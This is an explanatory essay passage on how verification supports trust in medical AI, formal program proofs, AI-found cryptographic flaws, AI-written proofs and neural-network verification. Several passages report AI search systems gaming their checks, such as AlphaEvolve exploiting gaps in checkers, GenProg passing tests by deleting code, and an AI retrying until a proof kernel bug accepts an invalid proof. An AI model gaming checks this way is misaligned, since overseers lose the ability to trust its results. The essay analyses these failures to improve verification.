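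Finally, a drug manufacturer has to keep making the same molecule, whereas an AI company can change its product overnight. The results of a three-year trial might then describe a system that no longer exists.

Software also has some advantages over drugs. A tester can run two versions of a program on the same scan, but a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. Testers can use huge numbers of old scans with known outcomes, and nobody gets hurt if the program misreads them. The maker of a faulty program can also correct every copy at once, if it still controls them.

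How well the comparison works therefore depends on the system. A frozen program that reads mammograms, with a radiologist checking its work, is quite like a drug in all of these respects. A general-purpose agent that writes code, sends messages and gets an update every few weeks is not much like one.

### Approving AI as medicine approves drugs

London proposed that regulators treat medical AI much as they treat drugs. They would approve a program for particular tasks, as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. Before approval, a trial would compare the program's effect on patients' health with that of current practice. Developers would look for the conditions in which the program is no longer accurate, and hospitals would keep checking it while they used it.

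*Randomised Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (Genin and Grote, 2021) reported that researchers had run only a handful of such trials. Most studies used old data from outside the clinic and measured stand-ins for patients' health. CAST had exposed the weakness of relying on such stand-ins when testing heart drugs.

Researchers in Sweden have since run a large trial that randomly assigned women attending breast screening either to two radiologists or to a radiologist working with AI. Ratti and Zuchowski cite the early results, from about 80,000 women, in which detection rates were similar and the radiologists using AI had much less work to do. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results for about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for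 pairs of radiologists, without raising more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, although that difference could have been due to chance.

The trial did not require anyone to explain how the program reads a scan. It is good evidence for using that program with a radiologist involved, but a hospital that removed the radiologist would need a new trial. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the arguments, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

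The FDA partly addresses the problem of updates by letting a company submit a plan that lists the changes it expects to make to a program and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. This works well for a program that is retrained on new scans every year. It is less useful for a new model whose abilities surprise its developers, because nobody can list those changes in advance.

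The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed in *Safe before sale* (2023) that regulators oversee the most capable general-purpose AI models the way the FDA oversees new drugs and devices. Developers would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it, and outside evaluators would keep checking it afterwards.

One objection is that the FDA approves a product for a stated use, and a general-purpose model has no single use. Drugs have a milder version of this problem, because doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other illnesses, often with little evidence. Regulators tolerate that partly because a doctor decides whether each patient should take the drug. Regulators could require separate approval for each high-risk use of a model, but that wouldn't cover what the model might do outside any approved use. Delay can also harm people, who go without a good product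 while its maker gathers evidence, as patients do with a good drug.

Ratti and Zuchowski think the comparison with drugs can guide research even if it can't show that trials will work for AI. They argue that trials don't succeed in medicine because doctors lack explanations, so finding the same lack in AI doesn't mean that trials will succeed there. Doctors learned from practice that trials work for drugs, and also how trials fail. The harm from learning this way was tolerable because most mistakes reached a limited number of people before somebody noticed.

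## What does a mathematical proof about a system guarantee?

A proof can cover every case, including inputs that nobody will ever try, whereas a clinical trial supports claims about people like those who took part. But the proof applies only to a mathematical description of the system. In *formal verification*, people write a program's specification and the behaviour of the machine it runs on as mathematics, then prove that the program meets the specification, usually with a computer checking each step.

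### Proving a tiny program correct

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the entry, and repeating. It has to find a position midway between a lower position *lo* and an upper position *hi*. The obvious way is to add them and halve the result:

*mid* = (*lo* + *hi*) / 2, rounded down

The specification lets the program assume that 0 ≤ *lo* ≤ *hi* and requires that *lo* ≤ *mid* ≤ *hi*, so that the search stays within the part of the list it is searching. The proof is that *lo* + *hi* is at least 2*lo* and at most 2*hi*, so half of it lies between *lo* and *hi*. Rounding down can't take it below *lo*, because *lo* is a whole number.

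Every step of this proof is valid, but its model of the machine is wrong because it uses ordinary arithmetic, in which numbers can be as large as we like. A computer stores each number in a fixed amount of space. For example, a small machine might store numbers from −128 to 127 and subtract 256 from any sum above 127. If *lo* is 100 and *hi* is 120, their sum should be 220, but the machine stores −36 and computes *mid* as −18.

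Experienced programmers have made this mistake. Jon Bentley proved a binary search correct in his book *Programming Pearls*, but Joshua Bloch (2006) reported in *Nearly All Binary Searches and Mergesorts are Broken* that the search contained this error. Bloch's own version for the Java language had the same error, which went unnoticed for about nine years. In that version, the error occurs only in lists of more than a billion entries.

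A safer program works out the distance first:

*d* = *hi* − *lo*
*h* = *d* / 2, rounded down
*mid* = *lo* + *h*

The theorem is now that for all whole numbers with 0 ≤ *lo* ≤ *hi* ≤ 127, these three steps on the small machine give *lo* ≤ *mid* ≤ *hi*. The proof covers each step in turn. The distance *d* is between 0 and 127, so it fits. Half of it, *h*, is between 0 and *d*, so it fits too. Then *mid* is at least *lo* and at most *lo* + *d*, which is *hi*, so it also fits and meets the specification.

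A computer can check this proof only if somebody writes it in the language of a *proof assistant* such as Lean or Rocq. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from a stated rule, such as the rule that adding the same number to both sides preserves an inequality, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. Nobody could prove the first version correct for the small machine, because valid steps don't lead to a false statement.

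On the small machine, a tester could try all 8,256 permitted pairs of numbers. A 64-bit machine has about 4 × 10<sup>37</sup> such pairs, and almost the same proof covers them all.

A checked proof is a *certificate*, an object that is hard to find but easy to check and whose validity implies a stated property. The property holds regardless of how the proof was found. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are therefore well suited to writing proofs, even though they sometimes make things up. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

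### What the checker cannot check

A program that always sets *mid* equal to *lo* meets the specification above, but it would make binary search go through the list one entry at a time. A better specification would require *mid* to be within half a step of the true middle. Rechecking the proof would not reveal that this requirement was missing.

The model of the program can be wrong, as can the model of the machine. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had an AI model rewrite some of the company's software in Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus think this is an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that a proof about the rewritten version covers only that version, so it may not apply to the original code if the AI mistranslated it.

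The kernel is itself a program, so it can have bugs. Kleppmann thinks it is virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past one, but *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau et al., 2020) reports that people found about one critical bug a year in Coq, now called Rocq. A person writing an honest proof is unlikely to hit such a bug, but an AI system that keeps trying until the kernel accepts its proof is more likely to, for the same reason that GenProg found flaws in its tests. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) says that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind, and that a separate validation tool is becoming standard.

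Finally, the hardware has to behave as the model describes. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let a program read memory the operating system had put off limits. The attack worked by timing how quickly the processor fetched data. Most models of a processor describe the results of its instructions and leave out how long they take, so a proof based on one of them would not have ruled out the attack.

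### How verified systems have fared

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating system core that controls what memory and devices other programs can use. Verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that testing had found 16 defects in the code and that verification found another 144. Their original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program.

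Attackers have also tested seL4 in practice. In a US military research programme, engineers installed it on an unmanned helicopter and gave a team of professional hackers control of one unverified part of the onboard computer. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the hackers could not break out of that part or disrupt the flight. One team's failure is limited evidence, but it concerns the property that the proof was meant to secure.

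CompCert is a verified compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. Its central theorem is that the translated program behaves like the original. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, compared CompCert with ordinary compilers. They generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and ran the compiled programs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in three years, and every compiler they tested, including CompCert, failed on at least one program.

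CompCert's errors were in parts its proof didn't cover. Some were in the unverified part that first reads the C code. Another arose because the model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could produce instructions the processor couldn't execute. The verified middle of the compiler had none of the errors that Yang and colleagues found in the same part of every other compiler they tested. They tested a later version for about six years of processor time and never found it producing wrong code.

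Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, studied three formally verified systems that coordinate several computers over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the user. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. They found no mistakes in the proved protocols, although such protocols are easy to get wrong.

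These studies suggest that proofs work as intended, and that testers of a verified system should focus on its assumptions. None of them measured how often verified systems fail in use, so they can't support a statistical guarantee for a new system.

### HAWK and the assumption that failed

Cryptographers also derive their designs from theory. A digital signature scheme lets someone sign a message with a secret key so that anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard.

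HAWK is based on a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The secret key gives a convenient description of the grid, and the public key gives a disguised one. HAWK's designers argued that, under certain idealised conditions, forging a signature would require solving a particular lattice problem. Nobody had proved that solving this problem or recovering the secret key was hard. People believed both were hard because experts had tried to find fast methods and failed. This is normal in cryptography, where no practical public-key scheme has an unconditional proof of security.

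HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack found by its model Claude Mythos Preview. The attack used a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that reviewers had missed, and it effectively halved the strength of the key. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the work of an attack, so cutting a 128-bit strength to 64 bits would divide the attacker's work by 2<sup>64</sup>, or about 18 billion billion.

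Constantin's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (2026) reports that finding the attack on HAWK took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The attack recovered a key for HAWK-256, a small version set as a challenge, in 3 hours and 42 minutes on one 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse* reports that HAWK's designers promptly withdrew it from the competition. No production system used HAWK, so nobody's data was at risk.

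Anthropic distinguishes flaws in an algorithm, like the one in the HAWK signature scheme, from the errors programmers make when they turn an algorithm into code. Formal verification can rule out the coding errors. A proof that a program carried out HAWK exactly as designed would be correct, but the signatures would still be much easier to forge than anyone had thought.

The theory limited the damage by reducing the security of a complicated scheme to a few stated problems. When one of them turned out to be easier than expected, cryptographers could work out what else was affected. SC Media reports that the attack does not extend to the other candidates for the standard or to lattice cryptography in general.

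The assumptions behind other schemes have also been challenged. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) describes a theoretical attack on the kind of lattice used in two existing standards, which remain secure because the attack is far from practical. Experts' failure to break a scheme is evidence that it is secure, but the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they tried. If $100,000 of computing can find what two years of review missed, the review was weaker evidence than it seemed. Likewise, a scheme that survives a long search by such AI models deserves more confidence than one that only people have examined.

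### The dispute over program proof

Computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about whether proving programs correct is worthwhile, or even possible. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) claimed that supporters of such proofs misunderstood why people believe mathematics. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, look for holes, simplify it and use the result in their own work. Nobody will do the same with a proof about a program, they said, because it is long, dull and of no use for anything else. They also expected the specification of a real program to be about as long and complicated as the program.

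Mechanical checking answers the first objection if people trust the proof checker's kernel, because the kernel can check millions of dull steps without skipping any. It doesn't answer the second, because someone still has to read a long specification and decide whether it captures what users need. A mistake there can be as hard to spot as a bug in the code.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that we can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, and only observation can show how it behaves. The article angered many computer scientists, and ten of them wrote to the journal to condemn it.

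Fetzer was right that no theorem can guarantee what a physical machine will do. But the same is true of bridge calculations, which engineers still have good reason to make. A proof's practical value depends on how closely the machine follows the model in the proof, and an ordinary processor follows its logic diagram far more closely than Thompson's tone circuit did.

Tony Hoare's *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996) examines why software mostly worked even though hardly any programmers had adopted proof. Hoare had devised one of the standard methods for proving programs correct, and he and other researchers had expected large programs to become dangerously unreliable unless programmers used such methods. He credited careful reviews, well-chosen tests, years of fixing errors in widely used products, and extra checks that programmers added in case another part of the program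 went wrong. He thought theory had helped indirectly, by improving programming languages and the way programmers think.

Hoare's explanation fits accidental failures better than deliberate attacks. If a bug affects one input in a trillion, ordinary users may never trigger it, but an attacker can look for that input and send it every time. AI has made such attacks easier. Gavran (2026) notes in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that AI has also revived interest in proof, because programmers no longer fully understand the code that AI agents write and because the same agents make proofs easier to produce.

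### AI-written proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests these libraries by running them on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes turning such tests into theorems. A test shows that a library did not crash on the inputs tried, whereas the theorem covers every input up to a set size.

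EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about 239 small test programs, each of which passes an input to one of the libraries. The proofs guarantee that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the test program will finish normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its built-in checks. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. The work took a few weeks and produced 180 million lines of proofs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

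That is much faster than seL4, which took 20 person-years, but the theorems are weaker. The seL4 proof covers what the code is supposed to do, while these theorems cover only a few things the code must not do. An image library that turned every photograph into a black rectangle would satisfy them. Most of libtiff's test scripts had the same weakness.

Many serious bugs never cause a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) discusses *logic bugs*, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. For example, a program may run smoothly while showing one customer another customer's bank statement. To prove that this can't happen, someone first has to write down the rule that customers may see only their own statements.

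The theorems also apply to a particular setting, in which each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory on a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. Most desktop computers and servers use other processors. An application might also call a library in ways that the 239 test programs never do.

Claude fixed some bugs before completing the proofs, and those fixes need their own review. A patch that made a library reject all input could prevent crashes as well as a real repair. Many of GenProg's patches similarly passed their tests by deleting code. There is no sign that Claude made such a patch. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes and has invited others to check them.

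Other projects have since gone further in some of these respects. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete program for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Leip's team, like Anthropic's, proved properties of the compiled program, so the proofs don't depend on the compiler being correct.

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One is that someone who steals a user's current keys can't read earlier messages. This guarantee is much closer to what users want than the absence of crashes, but it depends on cryptographic assumptions like the one that failed for HAWK. Signal's newer protocols rely partly on ML-KEM, one of the two standards in the Hacker News report.

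Lean's kernel has checked all of the Signal proofs, which run to about 6.5 million lines. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model whose correctness the kernel can't establish. Those lines are far easier to read than the full proofs, but they are still three times the length of seL4's code. Keles argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties someone has proved and the assumptions behind the proof. When proofs took years, researchers staked their reputations on choosing a worthwhile specification, but an AI system can now prove something trivial just as readily.

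### Checking the longest proof in mathematics

De Millo and his co-authors used ordinary mathematics as their model for how people come to trust a proof. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math tested a famous example by machine, the classification of finite simple groups. The classification is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, like a periodic table. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the original proof as about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, treat its history as a case study in trust and consensus, since hardly anyone could check so much alone.

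Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, rewrote the proof as 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Earlier projects were far smaller or slower. The checked proof of the four-colour theorem, a landmark in 2005, took about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). About seven weeks before Axiom's announcement, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reported that Claude had written a checked proof of Fermat's theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

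Axiom found many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints or omitted conditions, but 34 were noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification depends on. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that the theorem's 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is true, and Axiom proved it another way.

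The process that De Millo and colleagues admired let a false step stand for 40 years in one of the most important proofs in mathematics, although the result was correct. Reading, discussing and using a theorem seems to be better at showing whether it is true than whether every line of its proof is valid. Being right overall protects a program less, because one wrong line can be enough for an attacker.

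The classification also avoids a difficulty that remains for software, which is checking that the formal statement says what was intended. According to Scientific American, the theorem is quite simple and only the proof is gigantic. Mathematicians have spent decades studying the definitions it uses, so they can tell whether the statement in Lean is the one they meant. Very few programs have a specification that so many people have examined so closely.

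## Can a design found by search be proved safe afterwards?

A search can generate candidates, and a small trusted checker can accept or reject each one. This method lets people rely on proofs written by untrusted AI agents, and it also allows other designs found by search to be guaranteed by proof.

### A multiplication scheme that is hard to find and easy to check

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Take one with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), and another with rows (*e*, *f*) and (*g*, *h*). Their product is a third grid:

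| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | *ae* + *bg* | *af* + *bh* |
| Bottom | *ce* + *dg* | *cf* + *dh* |

Computing it this way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a scheme that needs only seven:

| Product | Multiplied out |
|---|---|
| *p*<sub>1</sub> = (*a* + *d*)(*e* + *h*) | *ae* + *ah* + *de* + *dh* |
| *p*<sub>2</sub> = (*c* + *d*)*e* | *ce* + *de* |
| *p*<sub>3</sub> = *a*(*f* − *h*) | *af* − *ah* |
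| *p*<sub>4</sub> = *d*(*g* − *e*) | *dg* − *de* |
| *p*<sub>5</sub> = (*a* + *b*)*h* | *ah* + *bh* |
| *p*<sub>6</sub> = (*c* − *a*)(*e* + *f*) | *ce* + *cf* − *ae* − *af* |
| *p*<sub>7</sub> = (*b* − *d*)(*g* + *h*) | *bg* + *bh* − *dg* − *dh* |

The top right entry is *p*<sub>3</sub> + *p*<sub>5</sub>, because the two *ah* terms cancel and leave *af* + *bh*. The bottom left is *p*<sub>2</sub> + *p*<sub>4</sub>, the top left is *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>4</sub> − *p*<sub>5</sub> + *p*<sub>7</sub>, and the bottom right is *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub> + *p*<sub>3</sub> + *p*<sub>6</sub>. Anyone can confirm these from the right-hand column in a few minutes. A single wrong sign in the scheme would leave a stray term, and the check would fail.

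Finding the scheme is much harder than checking it. Even if every coefficient has to be −1, 0 or 1, there are about 10<sup>40</sup> ways to choose seven products and combine them. Checking one candidate means comparing 64 numbers, because each of the four entries could contain any of 16 pairs of letters.

The check covers every pair of matrices, since the letters can stand for any numbers. They can also stand for smaller matrices, so the scheme can be used again for each of its own multiplications. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices then takes 49 multiplications instead of 64, and multiplying two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices takes about a quarter of the usual number. The check assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't limit the rounding errors on a real processor.

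### What AlphaTensor, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve found

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system that turns the search for such schemes into a game. The game starts with the table of numbers that a correct scheme must produce. Each move chooses one multiplication and subtracts its contribution from the table, and the aim is to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. A neural network guides the moves, but nobody has to trust it, because any game that reaches all zeros gives a correct scheme.

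AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's scheme and found one for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices that needs only 47 multiplications. The new scheme works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, because a leftover term such as 2*ae* disappears there but would make the answer wrong in ordinary arithmetic. The certificate that the scheme is correct therefore doesn't apply to ordinary numbers.

Fawzi and colleagues also searched for schemes that run fast on particular chips. A proof guarantees that these schemes give the right answer, but their speed has only been measured, and the measurements may not hold on a different chip.

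FunSearch evolves short programs. A language model writes variations on the best programs so far, and an evaluator runs and scores them. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used it to look for cap sets, collections of points on a grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. To check the set, a computer can take each of its 130,816 pairs of points, work out the one point that would complete a line, and confirm that the point isn't in the set.

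FunSearch also evolved rules for bin packing, in which a program must fit items into as few boxes as possible without knowing which items will come next. These rules beat widely used ones on standard sets of test cases. That is useful evidence for similar items, but nothing rules out the new rules doing worse on a different mix.

AlphaEvolve, a successor from Google DeepMind, can evolve whole files of code. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports a scheme that multiplies 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's. On more than 50 mathematical problems, the system matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. *ResearchEVO* (2026) criticizes the matrix scheme because no human can explain why its coefficients are optimal. People can rely on the scheme's answers without that explanation,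 but checking the scheme shows only that 48 multiplications are enough, not whether fewer would do.

The evidence for AlphaEvolve's engineering results is mostly measurement. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve made an important part of the code for training Gemini, Google's language model, 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Measurement is often enough here, because the only harm from a disappointing result is some lost speed.

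### When the checker leaks

A search will exploit gaps in a mathematical checker, just as GenProg exploited gaps in its tests. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and described a "cheating phenomenon". For example, some problems need a function that is positive everywhere, but a checker that tests only a finite list of points will accept a function that dips below zero between them.

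Exact arithmetic can close some of these gaps. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search that used ordinary computer arithmetic, which introduces small rounding errors. The researchers then rounded the result to exact fractions and recalculated everything. Where the calculation needed a logarithm, which usually isn't a fraction, they used a nearby fraction that could only weaken the final claim.

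Georgiev and colleagues also turned a result that had passed tests into a theorem. They were searching for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, on grids whose width is a prime number. They scored each construction on many large primes, but a good score did not guarantee that it would work for other primes. For one three-dimensional construction, a second AI system wrote a proof covering infinitely many primes and a third translated it into Lean. The four-dimensional proofs were too hard to translate, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

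David Dalrymple, who directs the Safeguarded AI research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, wants AI developers to train models on tasks with this kind of check. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he argues that a trusted proof kernel is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because the model has to prove its code correct in all cases.

He is right about test cases, but the specification can still be wrong. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration is a verified firewall, a program that decides which messages may enter a network. If the specification requires only that no forbidden message gets in, a firewall that blocks every message satisfies it.

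### Bounding a two-neuron network

A trained neural network is harder to check than a multiplication scheme because it doesn't come with a certificate. Someone has to state a property and then prove that the network has it.

For example, a network might have one input *x*, between −1 and 1, and two neurons. Each neuron outputs the signal it receives if that signal is positive, and zero otherwise. The first receives *x*, the second receives −*x*, and the network's output *y* is the sum of their outputs. If *y* must never exceed 1.5, trying a thousand values of *x* would leave all the values in between untested.

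*Bound propagation* carries a whole range of inputs through the network at once. The simplest version records the lowest and highest value each neuron can take. Both neurons' outputs lie between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows both neurons to output 1 together, which would require *x* to be both 1 and −1.

A better version tracks how each neuron depends on *x*. On this range, the first neuron's output is never above the line (*x* + 1)/2, and the second's is never above (1 − *x*)/2. When we add the two lines, *x* cancels and leaves 1, so *y* is at most 1 for every input and the property holds.

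In larger networks even the straight lines may be too loose. The verifier then splits the problem into cases, such as *x* above zero and *x* below zero. In each case here, one neuron is always off and the other passes on its signal, so the calculation is exact. But each neuron that could be either on or off may double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2<sup>300</sup> cases, or about 10<sup>90</sup>. Good verifiers avoid nearly all of these cases by splitting only where the bounds are too loose.

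### Collision-avoidance networks

The standard test for these methods is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. Researchers wrote ten properties to check, including that a network must not report the way as clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

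Some of the original proofs took days, and others never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, gave verifiers less than two minutes for each of 186 combinations of network and property. Three verifiers settled all 186. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47, each time with an input that violates it.

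These proofs are about the networks' advice. To prove that two aircraft won't collide, someone would also need a world model describing how the planes move, how accurate the sensors are and how quickly the pilots respond.

### How large a network can be verified?

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 of the properties set for it, each stating that small changes to certain pixels would not change the network's answer. Yet it proved only 123 of 200 similar properties for two vision transformers, a newer design of image network, with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The people who proposed those 200 had removed the easy cases, but the results still show that a network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify.

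Another verifier, ACT, reported proving all 200. That is weak evidence, because the proposers had also removed most of the cases where the property was known to fail. A verifier that always answered "holds" would have scored just as well, and the organisers rejected ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks.

Most of the image properties in the competition concern *robustness*, meaning that small changes to an image don't change the answer. Nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a stop sign, so researchers prove this narrower property instead. Each proof covers one image and its near copies. The share of test images with such a proof can support a statistical guarantee about new images from the same source.

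Even when networks are trained to be easy to verify, many of their answers often can't be proved correct and robust. One network described by Ladner and colleagues classified 84% of test images correctly. The verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was correct and robust for 66% of the test images when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57% and 35%.

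The closest the competition came to language models was a pair of tiny classifiers. One recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the property to be proved is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in a box around the numbers for a group of paraphrases. The property held for 418 boxes and failed for 662. The proofs did not cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a paraphrase nobody thought of could fall outside the box.

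Verification can also check a *Lyapunov function*, a certificate that a controlled system is stable. It gives each state a number, like height in a bowl, that is lowest at the target and falls at every step, so the system has to settle at the target. Such functions are hard to find, but researchers can train a network to act as one and then try to prove that its value always falls. Two verifiers settled all 80 such questions about a drone controller; 68 properties held and 12 failed. But another trained network stood in for the drone's physics, so the proofs apply to a real drone only to the extent that this network matches its physics.

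The verifiers are large programs with bugs. The competition's organisers rejected 94 answers from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN. When a verifier reports that a property fails, anyone can check by running the network on the counterexample. A claim that a property holds usually comes without a proof that a small, separate program could check, so people have to trust the whole verifier. The organisers hope eventually to require such proofs, which would matter more as AI writes more of the verifiers. Vibecheck, which two researchers created with Claude Code in two months, came second, and the organisers rejected none of its answers.

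### What Rice's theorem forbids

Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given behavioural property, such as never printing a forbidden word. The theorem applies to any property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

To see why, suppose such an algorithm existed. We could write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own code. If the result is that the program will never print the word, the program prints it. Otherwise, the program prints nothing. In both cases, the algorithm's result is wrong.

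The theorem does not rule out proofs about a particular program, such as those for seL4. It also allows a checker that sometimes answers "unknown", as long as its other answers are right. Such a checker is enough for the combined route, because the search only has to find one good candidate with a proof. The checker can discard everything else, including some safe designs that it can't verify.

Real computers have limited memory, so in principle someone could check any one of them by going through all its possible states. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that finite memory doesn't remove the limit on verification, because no algorithm can certify highly expressive systems infallibly, completely and tractably across all finite hardware. A checker that answers "unknown" in some cases is incomplete,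 but it can still be infallible and tractable.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* concludes more pessimistically from related theorems that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. That may be true of the AI's behaviour as a whole, but people can still prove limits on that behaviour. For example, the seL4 proof establishes limits on what an untrusted program can reach without predicting what the program will do.

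### Building from proven parts

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) use Rice's theorem to argue that developers should build AI systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to align arbitrary systems afterwards. They assume that a judge already exists, meaning a program that takes a system's input and output and decides whether the output is acceptable. They call a system aligned if the judge would accept its output for every input.

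That assumption leaves out much of the problem, as they acknowledge. Nobody knows how to write a judge that captures human values. A judge that checks one output at a time could also miss harm that builds up over many steps, such as a fraud made of individually harmless messages.

Melo and colleagues' claim that alignment is undecidable is correct for arbitrary programs, but it doesn't apply to a single pass through an ordinary neural network. They point out that such a pass always finishes and that its input has a fixed size, so one could try every input. They rightly call this intractable, since an ACAS Xu network with five 32-bit inputs has about 10<sup>48</sup> possible inputs. Yet verifiers prove or disprove properties of these networks in under two minutes, because they compute bounds that hold for whole ranges of inputs at once. For networks like these, the obstacle is the amount of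 computation needed, which depends on the network and the property.

The argument also assumes that a system built from proven parts is itself proven, which is true only if joining the parts preserves the property. Stacking layers preserves halting, since the stack finishes if every layer does. But many safety properties can be lost when parts are combined. For example, two heaters can each be safe on a circuit but overload it when both are on. Melo and colleagues give no set of parts and ways of joining them that preserves alignment in general, so they haven't shown that this part of the plan works.

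An architecture can guarantee simpler properties whatever the training produces. In one of their examples, a final step forces a network's confidence score to lie between 0 and 1. They also propose a filter that runs the judge on every output and substitutes a safe default if the judge rejects it. This applies the combined route while the system runs, and it requires no proof about the network except that it finishes. It needs a fast, reliable judge and a default that is always safe. Such a default is easier to find for a chatbot, which can decline to answer, than for an aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air.

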